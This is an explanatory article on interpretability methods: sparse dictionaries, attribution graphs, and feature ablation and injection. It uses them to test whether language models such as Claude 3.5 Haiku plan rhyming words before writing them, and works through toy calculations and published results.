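# Testing what a language model plans to say by changing its internal features

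## What is a feature, and what would it mean for a model to plan a word?

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and at each step the model computes only scores for the possible next tokens. This procedure does not require the model to choose a word in advance, but some writing seems to call for it. The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense while leading to a rhyme, and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word that has not been written yet.

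Researchers can test whether a model settles on such words early. They look for a representation of the later word in the model's internal activity, remove it or replace it with that of another word, and see whether the text changes to match. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

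### From text to the next token

The models discussed here are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. A token's place in the sequence is called its position, and each position has its own vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the layers' outputs there. This sum is called the residual stream, and later layers take it as input. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations.

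A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention assigns weights to the earlier positions and uses them to copy some of the information there to the current position. The MLP works within one position, using a collection of neurons (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, and the MLP multiplies that neuron's fixed vector by the number and adds the result to the stream.

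When a transformer generates text, each position can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. If the activations at the start of a line represent the word that will end it, that representation can influence the ending in two ways. Attention can retrieve it at a later position, or the representation can change the words in between, which then affect the rest of the line as any text would.

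After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing the residual stream at the final position with that token's vector. These scores are called logits, and the vectors make up the unembedding matrix. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

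There are then two ways to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Greedy output is the same on every run, which makes a changed word easy to spot, but it can hide large changes in probability. If an intervention cut the probability of a word from 90% to 55%, the greedy output would not change. Lindsey and colleagues used greedy output for their main example of a couplet, and for some experiments they drew 500 samples to estimate how likely each final word was.

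### Why single neurons looked unreadable

It is hard to find a word inside a model by looking at individual neurons, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Elhage and colleagues developed the standard explanation, superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other. If some overlap is allowed, a network can use many more directions and so represent more concepts than it has neurons. This works because the concepts are sparse, meaning that any given text involves only a few of them. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, most of the potential interference between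 overlapping directions therefore never occurs.

Three concepts can fit into two dimensions if they seldom occur together. For example, three arrows of length 1, one per concept, can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of the current activation with each arrow gives a reading for that concept. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, so ignoring negative readings gives exactly the right answer. If the first two are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which still identify the right concepts but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The three arrows cannot all line up with the plane's two axes, so if the axes are neurons, at least one concept involves both neurons, and a neuron takes part in more than one concept.

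Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer accepts this explanation. Cammarata's October 2026 essay argues that the field misread its early evidence, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost intact. The count rises with model size, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, so there would be a great many neurons to interpret even if each one were perfectly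 readable.

The dispute is unresolved, but the planning experiments don't depend heavily on its outcome. They need a direction that stands for a word and that the model uses, and whether that direction runs along one neuron or across hundreds is secondary. The two approaches also overlap, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features from one popular kind of dictionary are "neurons in disguise".

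### How a sparse dictionary finds features

A sparse dictionary is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites those activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can name. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding from the 1990s.

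One widely used kind of dictionary is the transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, in two steps:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. The transcoder takes the dot product of h with each row, adds a constant from b_enc, and applies the function f, which in the simplest case turns negative numbers into zero. The result, z, lists how active each feature is, and most of its entries are zero. The transcoder then multiplies each feature's column of the decoder matrix W_dec by that feature's activation. The sum of these scaled columns and the constant vector b_dec is ŷ, an estimate of the MLP's actual output.

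The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what the feature writes into the model. To change a feature, researchers change its entry in z and pass the difference to the model through the decoder.

The list z is much longer than the vector it describes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied planning in the open Qwen-3 models with transcoders of this kind, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives their size as 163,840 features. With so many to choose from, something has to keep the number of active features down. Training does this by minimising a sum of two terms:

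‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the MLP's true output y and the estimate. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate estimate.

Two other kinds of dictionary appear in the planning literature. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but it reconstructs its own input, a vector of activations, from a few features. It describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder replaces a step of computation, so researchers can trace how features in one layer activate features in the next.

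The cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, extends this across the whole depth of the model. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The estimate for the MLP at layer ℓ therefore sums contributions from all the layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

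where a(1) holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, and so on. If several layers in a row reinforce the same concept, a per-layer transcoder tends to show a chain of near-copies, while a CLT can show one feature. The price is a larger training bill, and some awkward choices about which layers to intervene on. The CLT that Lindsey and colleagues used for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

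No dictionary copies the model perfectly. The difference y − ŷ is the reconstruction error, the part of the MLP's output that no feature accounts for, and it is substantial. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. Agreement was harder to achieve because they excluded prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident, but errors also accumulate from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, researchers add the error back as a fixed term so that the sums match the original model exactly, but they still cannot interpret what the error contains. A model could represent a planned word there, and a search through its features would miss it.

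These transcoders also leave attention unexplained, because they replace only the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so their method can trace a word from an earlier position to a later one but can't explain why the model attended to the earlier position.

### How a feature gets its label

Training a dictionary produces numbers, and people (or, increasingly, other language models) have to interpret them. To interpret a feature, Hanna and Ameisen collect the texts on which it is most active. They also compute the dot product of its decoder vector with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. The feature directly promotes the tokens with the highest products and suppresses those with the lowest.

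The texts that activate a feature can suggest a different label from the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes words to do with war. Either kind of evidence alone would give a misleading label, but together they point to phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". In systematic tests, labels based on activating texts were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while those based on promoted tokens were better at predicting how amplifying it changes the output. Labels that combined the evidence did best overall. Researchers still tend to rely more on the texts. For example, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model write the labels, with instructions to treat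 promoted tokens as noisy unless they form a clear pattern.

Ameisen and colleagues sort features roughly by layer. Input features, common in early layers, respond to particular tokens. Output features, common in late layers, promote particular tokens and usually have labels such as "say rabbit". The features in between are more abstract and harder to label. A planned word should show up among these. A feature that strongly promoted "rabbit" at the start of a line would tend to make the model write "rabbit" right away, so a useful plan has to represent the word without immediately producing it. A feature labeled "rabbit" is not necessarily part of such a plan. The label means that the feature is active on texts about rabbits, and a model may well represent rabbits at some position for reasons unrelated to what it will write six words later.

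### One couplet, two explanations

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and relate to a person grabbing a carrot.

The model could have managed this by improvisation. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" one word at a time, choosing each word because it follows sensibly from the text so far, and the rhyme would affect only the last word. At that point, attention would retrieve the sound of "grab it" from the end of the first line, the mentions of a carrot and hunger would make a hungry animal likely, and "rabbit" would score well on both counts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the researchers expected this strategy, with two parallel paths,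 one for sense and one for sound, meeting at the final word. Its weakness is that the earlier words may leave no room for a rhyme that fits.

On the planning account, the choice comes earlier. At the line break, before the first word of the second line, the model's activations already represent "rabbit" as a possible ending, and later positions use this representation. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which the early representation causes the later word to appear, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words in between so that they lead to that word. With backward planning, the model would write "like a starving" partly because it leads to "rabbit".

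The finished couplet alone can't show which of these accounts is correct, because they all predict the same seven words. They predict different results if a researcher changes the representation at the line break, for instance by replacing "rabbit" with "green".

| | Remove "rabbit" at the line break | Put "green" there instead |
|---|---|---|
| Improvisation | The line still tends to end in "rabbit" | The line still tends to end in "rabbit" |
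| Forward planning only | A different last word, after much the same words as before | "Green" comes last, whether or not it fits |
| Forward and backward planning | A different last word, and different words leading to it | The whole line leads up to "green" |

A model might also plan only in part, choosing the sound of the rhyme at the line break and the word itself at the end. Removing the "rabbit" feature early would then do little, while removing the feature for the "-abbit" sound would change which words could finish the line.

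The bottom two rows of the table differ only in the middle of the line, so researchers have to let the model write the whole line again to tell them apart. If they kept the original words "His hunger was like a starving" in place and measured only how likely "rabbit" is to come next, they would see the same drop from forward planning alone as from forward planning combined with backward planning.

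## How is a feature removed or replaced, and how is the effect measured?

To replace "rabbit" with "green" at the line break, a researcher must find the features that represent those words among hundreds of thousands or even millions of features, change them, and measure the effect on the text. Each step can be done in more than one way, and the published planning tests differ in how they do most of the steps.

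### Tracing a word back to its causes

The top-down way to find features is to let the model write its line and then work backwards from the last word. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of the influences behind one particular token. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another that it affects directly, and carries a number:

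A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the output of s, after passing through the residual stream and attention, lines up with what the target t responds to. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors between steps, so that this weight is a fixed number. The input to each feature is then the sum of its incoming edges.

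One backward pass from a target node gives all the edges that lead into that node. Hanna and Ameisen repeat this for up to 7,500 of the most influential features, which takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of one node on another is then the product of the edges along a path, summed over all the paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the matrix of influences is

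B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose a "say rabbit" feature supplies 60% of the input to the "rabbit" logit, and a "rabbit" feature at the newline supplies half the input to "say rabbit". The path through "say rabbit" then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the newline feature's influence on the logit. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the number of nodes from 236 to 55.

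Many of the surviving nodes have nearly the same role. A prompt containing the word "Digital" activated three features for that word, each tuned to different cases and contexts, and all three fed the same later features. Researchers group such nodes by hand into a supernode and treat it as a unit, because changing only one member would often have little effect while the others still fed the same later features. Large dictionaries make this worse by splitting concepts into more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so supernodes depend partly on the researcher's judgment. To limit the influence of hindsight, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before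 measuring the effect of any intervention.

In the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to features at the newline, including some for "rabbit" and others for "habit". This is only a hypothesis, because the graph describes a stand-in for the model, with features in place of MLPs, and the stand-in may reach the same output by another route. Ameisen and colleagues checked how well such graphs match the model on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the graph and recording how the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. That is good enough to suggest where to intervene, but the intervention is still needed to test the hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

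Reading graphs by hand is slow, so Hanna and Ameisen wrote rules to find planning features automatically across hundreds of prompts. In their "a" or "an" task, a feature counts as a planning feature if it is active on the last token of the prompt and either promotes the planned word (or the start of it) or has that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. Rhymes needed a different rule because Qwen-3 models tend to represent a sound like "-ayed" with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. A rhyme feature's ten most activating tokens must be short, and no more than five of them may be the same word. At least seven must also share an opening vowel or a closing consonant. Hanna and Ameisen report that this rule rarely misidentifies features but misses a fair number of real rhyme features.

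### Searching the dictionary for a word

The bottom-up method starts from the dictionary of features and doesn't require a finished line. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested whether the Haiku result extends to small open models. Jacopin compared every feature's decoder vector with every token's vector and kept the features whose closest tokens were clean English words. Jacopin then looked up those words in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and grouped them by their sounds from the last stressed vowel onward. This produced 287 features covering 98 words in 35 rhyme groups for one cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. The scan takes three or four minutes on a consumer graphics card.

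The two searches can find quite different features. A decoder scan finds features that promote a word directly, which are poor candidates for storing it until later. It would miss a plan stored in features that promote "rabbit" only indirectly, by activating other features. The scan also ignores the prompt, so the features it finds may be inactive in the poem under study. A top-down search avoids both problems, since every feature in the graph is active and contributes to the chosen word. But because it starts from a particular output, it cannot find a candidate word that the model represented but that had no influence on the word it wrote. It also needs a second text to supply the replacement feature. Lindsey and colleagues took their "green" feature from a different poem.

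Either search can also find a feature that covers a group of words. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". Researchers can use this feature to steer the model towards that rhyme.

### Changing the activations

Once the features are known, the change itself is a short sum. Let h now stand for the residual stream at the chosen position, just after an MLP has added its output. Each feature f has a current activation a_f and a decoder vector d_f, and the researcher chooses a new activation a'_f. The altered stream is

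h' = h + Σ (a'_f − a_f) d_f

where the sum runs over the features to be changed. Because the formula adds only a difference, everything else in h stays as it was. That includes the reconstruction error, so if part of the planned word sits there, it survives the intervention.

The named interventions differ only in the choice of a'_f:

| Intervention | New activation | What it adds to h |
|---|---|---|
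| Ablation | 0 | −a_f d_f |
| Suppression by a factor k | −k a_f | −(1 + k) a_f d_f |
| Injection of an inactive feature at strength c | c | +c d_f |
| Swap | Suppress or ablate one feature, inject another | The sum of the two changes |

Researchers can also boost a feature that is already active. Hanna and Ameisen ablated planning features on prompts where a model used the right article, and multiplied the features' activations by 5 on prompts where it used the wrong one. To replace one rhyme with another, they multiplied the activations of the old rhyme's features by −3 and set the new rhyme's features to 7 times their activation in the couplet they came from. They found both factors by trial and error.

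Some studies set activations to fixed values instead of multiplying them. Jacopin set the features of the natural rhyme to −s and the injected feature to +s, and tried eight values of s from 0.5 to 100. The distinction matters when a feature is inactive, because multiplying its activation of zero by −3 changes nothing, whereas setting it to −10 pushes the model away from a word the feature was not promoting.

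Interventions often push features well beyond their natural range. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push activations below zero to change the output, and they injected features at much higher activations than they normally reach. They suspect that the features they change capture only part of the mechanism, so a stronger push has to make up for the rest. The strength needed also depends on the size of the supernode. In their acronym example, a supernode with a single feature had little effect at −1 times its original activation and a clear one at −5. A strong enough push can also create effects of its own, so any report of the result should include the multiplier used.

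### A toy example

The following invented model uses numbers small enough to check by hand. The residual stream at the newline has two axes, rabbit and green. Its state is (2, 0), meaning the rabbit feature has an activation of 2 and the green feature is off. Attention copies this state, scaled by half, to the last position before the rhyme, so that position receives x = (1, 0). The three candidate words there are "rabbit", with a logit of 2x₁, "green", with a logit of 2x₂, and "habit", with a constant logit of 1 that represents support from elsewhere in the text.

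At baseline, the logits of "rabbit", "habit" and "green" are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their total of 11.11 gives probabilities of .67, .24 and .09. The same calculation gives the probabilities in the other rows.

| Change at the newline | State there | x | rabbit | habit | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | .67 | .24 | .09 |
| Ablate rabbit | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | .21 | .58 | .21 |
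| Inject green at 2, leave rabbit | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | .42 | .16 | .42 |
| Suppress rabbit to −2, inject green at 2 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | .01 | .27 | .72 |

Ablation removes the model's preference for "rabbit". "Habit" then becomes the most likely word, because its support did not come from the newline. The probability of "green" also rises, from .09 to .21, even though nothing promoted it, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the probability lost by "rabbit" goes to the other words. Injecting "green" alone only makes it as likely as "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green" together makes "green" the clear favourite, so many planning tests combine the two.

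The toy model covers only the last word. It contains no words in between, so it can illustrate forward planning but not backward planning.

### Features that write to many layers

The formula applies unchanged to a per-layer transcoder, but a cross-layer feature has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding the change at every layer as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

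For example, suppose the MLP in layer 2 writes 1 unit of "rabbit", and the MLP in layer 3 responds to that unit by writing 1 more. A single cross-layer feature represents both, with a decoder value of 1 for each layer. Ablating it should remove 2 units and leave 0. But subtracting 1 at layer 2 already stops layer 3 from adding its unit, so subtracting another 1 at layer 3 leaves −1. The intervention then suppresses "rabbit" instead of only ablating the feature. Over many layers the excess can grow large. Jacopin applied each change at the feature's own layer and all later ones, so this problem may also affect those results.

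Constrained patching avoids the problem by using the MLP outputs from the original run. For each layer in a chosen range, researchers calculate what that output would be with the feature changed. They then hold the outputs at these values and let the model compute normally from the end of the range. In the example, the original outputs were 1 and 1 and the changed outputs are 0 and 0, so the total is 0 as intended.

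The drawback is that someone has to choose the range. A range that ends too early leaves out much of what the feature writes, and one that extends too far overwrites the steps through which the feature works. In the acronym example, features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond that promote the letters of the answer. A range that covers those layers holds their MLP outputs fixed, so they can't change when "Analytics" is removed, and the effect on the answer should shrink. If the range covered the entire model, nothing would be free to change. Ameisen and colleagues typically try many end points and report the one with the largest effect, which is a reasonable way to locate a mechanism but tends to overstate the size of its effect.

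Constrained patching also guarantees that some of a graph's predictions will be confirmed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Within the range, suppressing A must lower B by the amount in the graph, because the method fixes everything else that could affect B. The informative result is whether C and the word change too. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the model's actual output.

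Iterative patching lets the features inside the range respond to the change. Researchers change a feature at one layer, recompute the features at the next layer from the altered stream, and repeat this to the end of the range. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but each round of encoding and decoding adds to the error. Hanna and Ameisen used a third variant to isolate direct effects. They changed the planning features while freezing all the others, so that a feature for "accountant" could raise the probability of "an" only directly, not by activating a "say an" feature.

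Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns from the original run during their interventions. In the toy example, the last position still receives exactly half of the newline state, even if the intervention has changed that state. An intervention can change the information that attention copies, but not how much is copied from each position, so the test misses any effect that a planned word has by increasing attention to the position that holds it. When the model writes a whole new line, only the patterns within the prompt can stay fixed, because the new text has no earlier patterns to reuse.

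### Choosing the position

Researchers must also choose where in the text to intervene. An attribution graph can help because each of its nodes belongs to a particular position. Lindsey and colleagues used their graph to choose the newline. Hanna and Ameisen chose the end of the first line for their rhyme experiments because the rhyme features in their graphs were active there.

A position sweep tests such a choice by repeating the same intervention at each token in turn. If only one position has an effect, the model's output is most sensitive to the change there, but the model may hold its plan elsewhere. In the toy example, the full swap adds (−4, 2) to the newline state, and attention halves this before it reaches the end of the line. Adding (−4, 2) directly at the last position makes x equal to (−3, 2) and raises the probability of "green" to .95, well above the .72 from the newline,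 even though the choice of rhyme in this model comes from the newline. A sweep suggests planning only if the change works at a position some way before the word.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines a planning site by its causal effect on the output. A position and layer qualify if replacing the activations there with those from a run that leads to a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards that rhyme. They do not qualify just because the upcoming rhyme can be decoded from the activations.

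The amount of text in the prompt matters as much as the position. In most of Jacopin's sweeps, the prompt stops just before the rhyming word, so the model has only one word left to write. In another set, it stops at the newline, so the model has to write the whole line. The first setup is quicker and more precise, but it leaves the model little to plan because the rest of the line is already written.

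### Reading out the effect

The simplest measure of the effect is the probability of the next token. Computing it takes one pass through the model and no sampling. It suits cases where the word that depends on the plan comes next, such as the choice between "a" and "an" or the missing last word of an otherwise complete couplet.

Jacopin recommends reporting the injected word's probability and the baseline, not only the ratio between them. One intervention in Jacopin's study made the injected word 157 times more likely, but its probability was still less than five in a million, far too low for the word to turn up in sampled text. Jacopin therefore sorts effects by absolute size and calls them behavioral only if the injected word reaches a probability of at least 0.1.

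To test an earlier position, researchers can keep the words of the original line, intervene at the newline and measure the probability of the final word. Because the text is the same in every condition, this separates the newline's effect on the final word from any effect of changed wording. It can also understate the plan's influence, because the fixed words still favour the original rhyme. In the carrot couplet, the final word would still follow "like a starving" after the plan had changed to "green".

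In the most demanding measurement, the model writes the line again many times, and researchers count how often it ends in the target word. Lindsey and colleagues did this with 500 lines for the carrot couplet. In a broader test, they injected planned words into 25 randomly chosen poems and counted the lines that ended in the injected word. Small samples make this measurement imprecise. If the true share is 50%, an estimate from 500 lines is usually within about 4 percentage points of it, while one from 20 lines can easily be off by 20 points. Jacopin first used 20 lines per condition on a single prompt, found that this could not distinguish a baseline near zero from any share below 40%, and used up to 720 lines in the repeat.

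Researchers also have to decide what counts as a hit. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the injected word itself, while Hanna and Ameisen accepted any word with the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen used the pronouncing dictionary to compare the vowels and final consonants, and separately counted looser rhymes that share only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page". A looser rule produces more hits by chance, so researchers have to apply the same rule to lines written without any intervention.

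None of these figures measures backward planning directly, so Hanna and Ameisen tested for it separately. They took the line a model wrote while steered towards a new rhyme and the line it wrote without steering, and removed the last word from each. They then gave each line back to the model, steered the model towards the new rhyme again, and checked how often it produced a word that rhymed. If the model had shaped the steered line to suit the new rhyme, it should produce that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original.

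### An open tool for these tests

Lindsey and colleagues worked with a private model and a private dictionary, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat their experiments. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that made the method available for open models. The library computes attribution graphs, displays them for labelling and grouping, and carries out interventions. At its release it handled models with 14 billion parameters, while earlier public work of this kind had stopped at 2 billion. Anthropic credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two of its research fellows.

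An intervention in circuit-tracer specifies a layer, position, feature and new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3. The library uses iterative patching by default but also offers constrained and direct-effects patching, so two studies that use it may have run different interventions.

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a factual question, using Gemma 2 2B and a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Its attribution graph contained a group of Texas features at the word "Dallas", and the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland contained a group of California features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to 10 times their original activations, and used constrained patching over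 layers 16 to 21, a range late enough to include all the changed features. "Sacramento" rose to 30% and became the most likely answer, while "Austin" fell to 9%. A planning test uses the same steps, but the altered position must come well before the word it is meant to change.

The range of models has grown since. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, lists dictionaries for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can browse features and build graphs without writing code, has added a separate tool that also traces attention, which the original graphs leave out.

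The same PyPI list includes the Gemma and Llama cross-layer transcoders, which Jacopin searched from the bottom up on the grounds that no tool could build attribution graphs for them on consumer hardware. But Hanna and colleagues built their graphs with one of these transcoders. They recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for work on Gemma 2 2B, and Jacopin's card has slightly more than that. A top-down search of at least Gemma 2 2B therefore looks feasible, and it could find planning features that a decoder scan would miss.

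## What happened when the planned rhyme was changed in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it in March 2025. Most of the evidence comes from the carrot couplet, and the rest comes from a test on 25 other poems.

### The candidate words at the newline

The model had followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline between the two lines.

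The path starts at "it", the last word of the first line. Features there activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activate the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline. Other features support words that contain the "ab" sound of "grab", so both syllables of the rhyme are represented. At the end of the second line, the candidate features activate "say rabbit" features, which raise the logit of "rabbit".

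Lindsey and colleagues also found a late-layer feature connected with "rabbit" that lowers the word's logit rather than raising it. The feature is active just before the word and raises the logits of the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect, but are not sure, that such features regulate the model's confidence. Suppressing this one would make "rabbit" more likely, so someone who chose features by their label alone could get a misleading result.

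Lindsey and colleagues see the two candidate words as a sign of planning, because they suggest that the model represents alternatives and does not simply predict its own output. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that only predicts its output could also represent two words when either might come. The case for planning therefore depends on the interventions.

### Changing only the last word

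In the first set of interventions, the researchers changed features at the newline and measured the probability of the last word, with the rest of the line as the model had originally written it. They made four kinds of change:

- Suppressing the planned words tests whether the choice of "rabbit" depends on them.
- Suppressing the features for rhyme sounds tests the step before, in which the sound of the first line brings up candidate words.
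- Injecting a different word tests whether the newline can lead the model to an ending it had not chosen.
- Injecting a different rhyme sound tests the same thing for a whole group of endings.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the planning features strongly influenced the probability of the last word. This effect is evidence of forward planning, and constrained patching does not guarantee such a change in the output.

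### Moving the intervention along the line

The researchers next suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at each token in turn. The "green" feature came from another poem, where it had played the same role as "rabbit" did here. It is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when the word is misspelled. The intervention had an effect only when applied at the newline.

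In Haiku, injecting "green" near the end of the line, just before the last word, did nothing. This suggests, as the earlier tests could not, that the injection doesn't simply make the model more inclined to write "green" next. If it did, it should work best at that late position, as in the toy example above, where a swap at the last position had a larger effect than one at the newline. One plausible reason the late injection failed in Haiku is that this "green" feature represents the word without directly promoting it, so later steps have to turn it into output, and those steps take their input from the newline.

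Jacopin separates three claims in this result: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline rather than the token just before the rhyme, and features for the planned word are active at the newline before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, since an intervention that worked only right before the last word would also satisfy it. All three claims hold for Haiku's couplet, but Jacopin could reproduce only the first in small open models.

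However, the sweep is not a completely fair comparison between positions. Lindsey and colleagues note that the planned-word features are active only at the newline. If they suppressed these features by multiplying their activations, as they usually do, the suppression had no effect at other positions, where their activations were already zero. The newline would then be the only position where the sweep removed "rabbit" as well as injecting "green". A cleaner sweep would always suppress "rabbit" at the newline and vary only where "green" is injected.

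Features are rarely active at just one position. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar connections at each. In other tasks, they also found important information stored at newlines and punctuation marks. For instance, features for harmful requests are often active on the newlines that follow a user's message. The newline in the couplet may therefore be one example of a more general way of storing information.

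### The words before the rhyme

To look for backward planning, the researchers built a second attribution graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline. These activate comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and promote "like". This suggests that the model wrote a comparison because that is a natural way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit.

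*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that suppressing "rabbit" changed the ending "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed to fit "habit". The comparison disappeared, and "powerful" replaced "starving", which would make little sense with "habit".

Changing the features at the newline also changes non-rhyming words earlier in the line, which is the most direct evidence that the plan affects more than the rhyme. Improvisation cannot easily explain this, although it can explain why a model that can't write "rabbit" falls back on "habit", since few other words rhyme with "grab it". The earlier changes could also come from association. Animals are common in similes, so "rabbit" features might raise the probability of "like" without the model working out how to reach the end of the line. The graph shows that the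 influence exists, but it does not distinguish between planning and association.

The researchers then repeated their earlier interventions and let the model rewrite the whole second line, taking 500 samples for each experiment. The model restructured the line to end in a word that matched the intervention. According to Anthropic, injecting "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

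The second line no longer rhymed, even though the first line was still there and the model could have checked its last word against "grab it" before writing it. Either the model makes no such check or the injected plan was strong enough to override it. Both possibilities fit the path in the attribution graph, where the sound of the first line acts by selecting candidate words at the newline. That selection has already happened by the time a researcher replaces the candidate.

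### Injecting words into 25 other poems

All these results come from one couplet. In the broader test on 25 randomly chosen poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected the features for "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They list four poems as examples of success, and the endings of the lines show how the model coped:

| First line ends in | Original second line ends in | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
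|---|---|---|---|
| light | night | "a lone white rabbit" | "verdant green" |
| fall | all | "like a timid hare" | "wet and green" |
| delight | might | "hop and bounce like a rabbit" | "vibrant and green" |
| Claude | flawed | "chat like a rabbit" | "helpful and green" |

These poems had nothing to do with rabbits, yet each of the eight altered lines leads grammatically to its new ending. None of the lines rhymes. The new word also comes at the end of each line, whereas the model could have mentioned a rabbit anywhere in the line if the injection had only made rabbits the topic.

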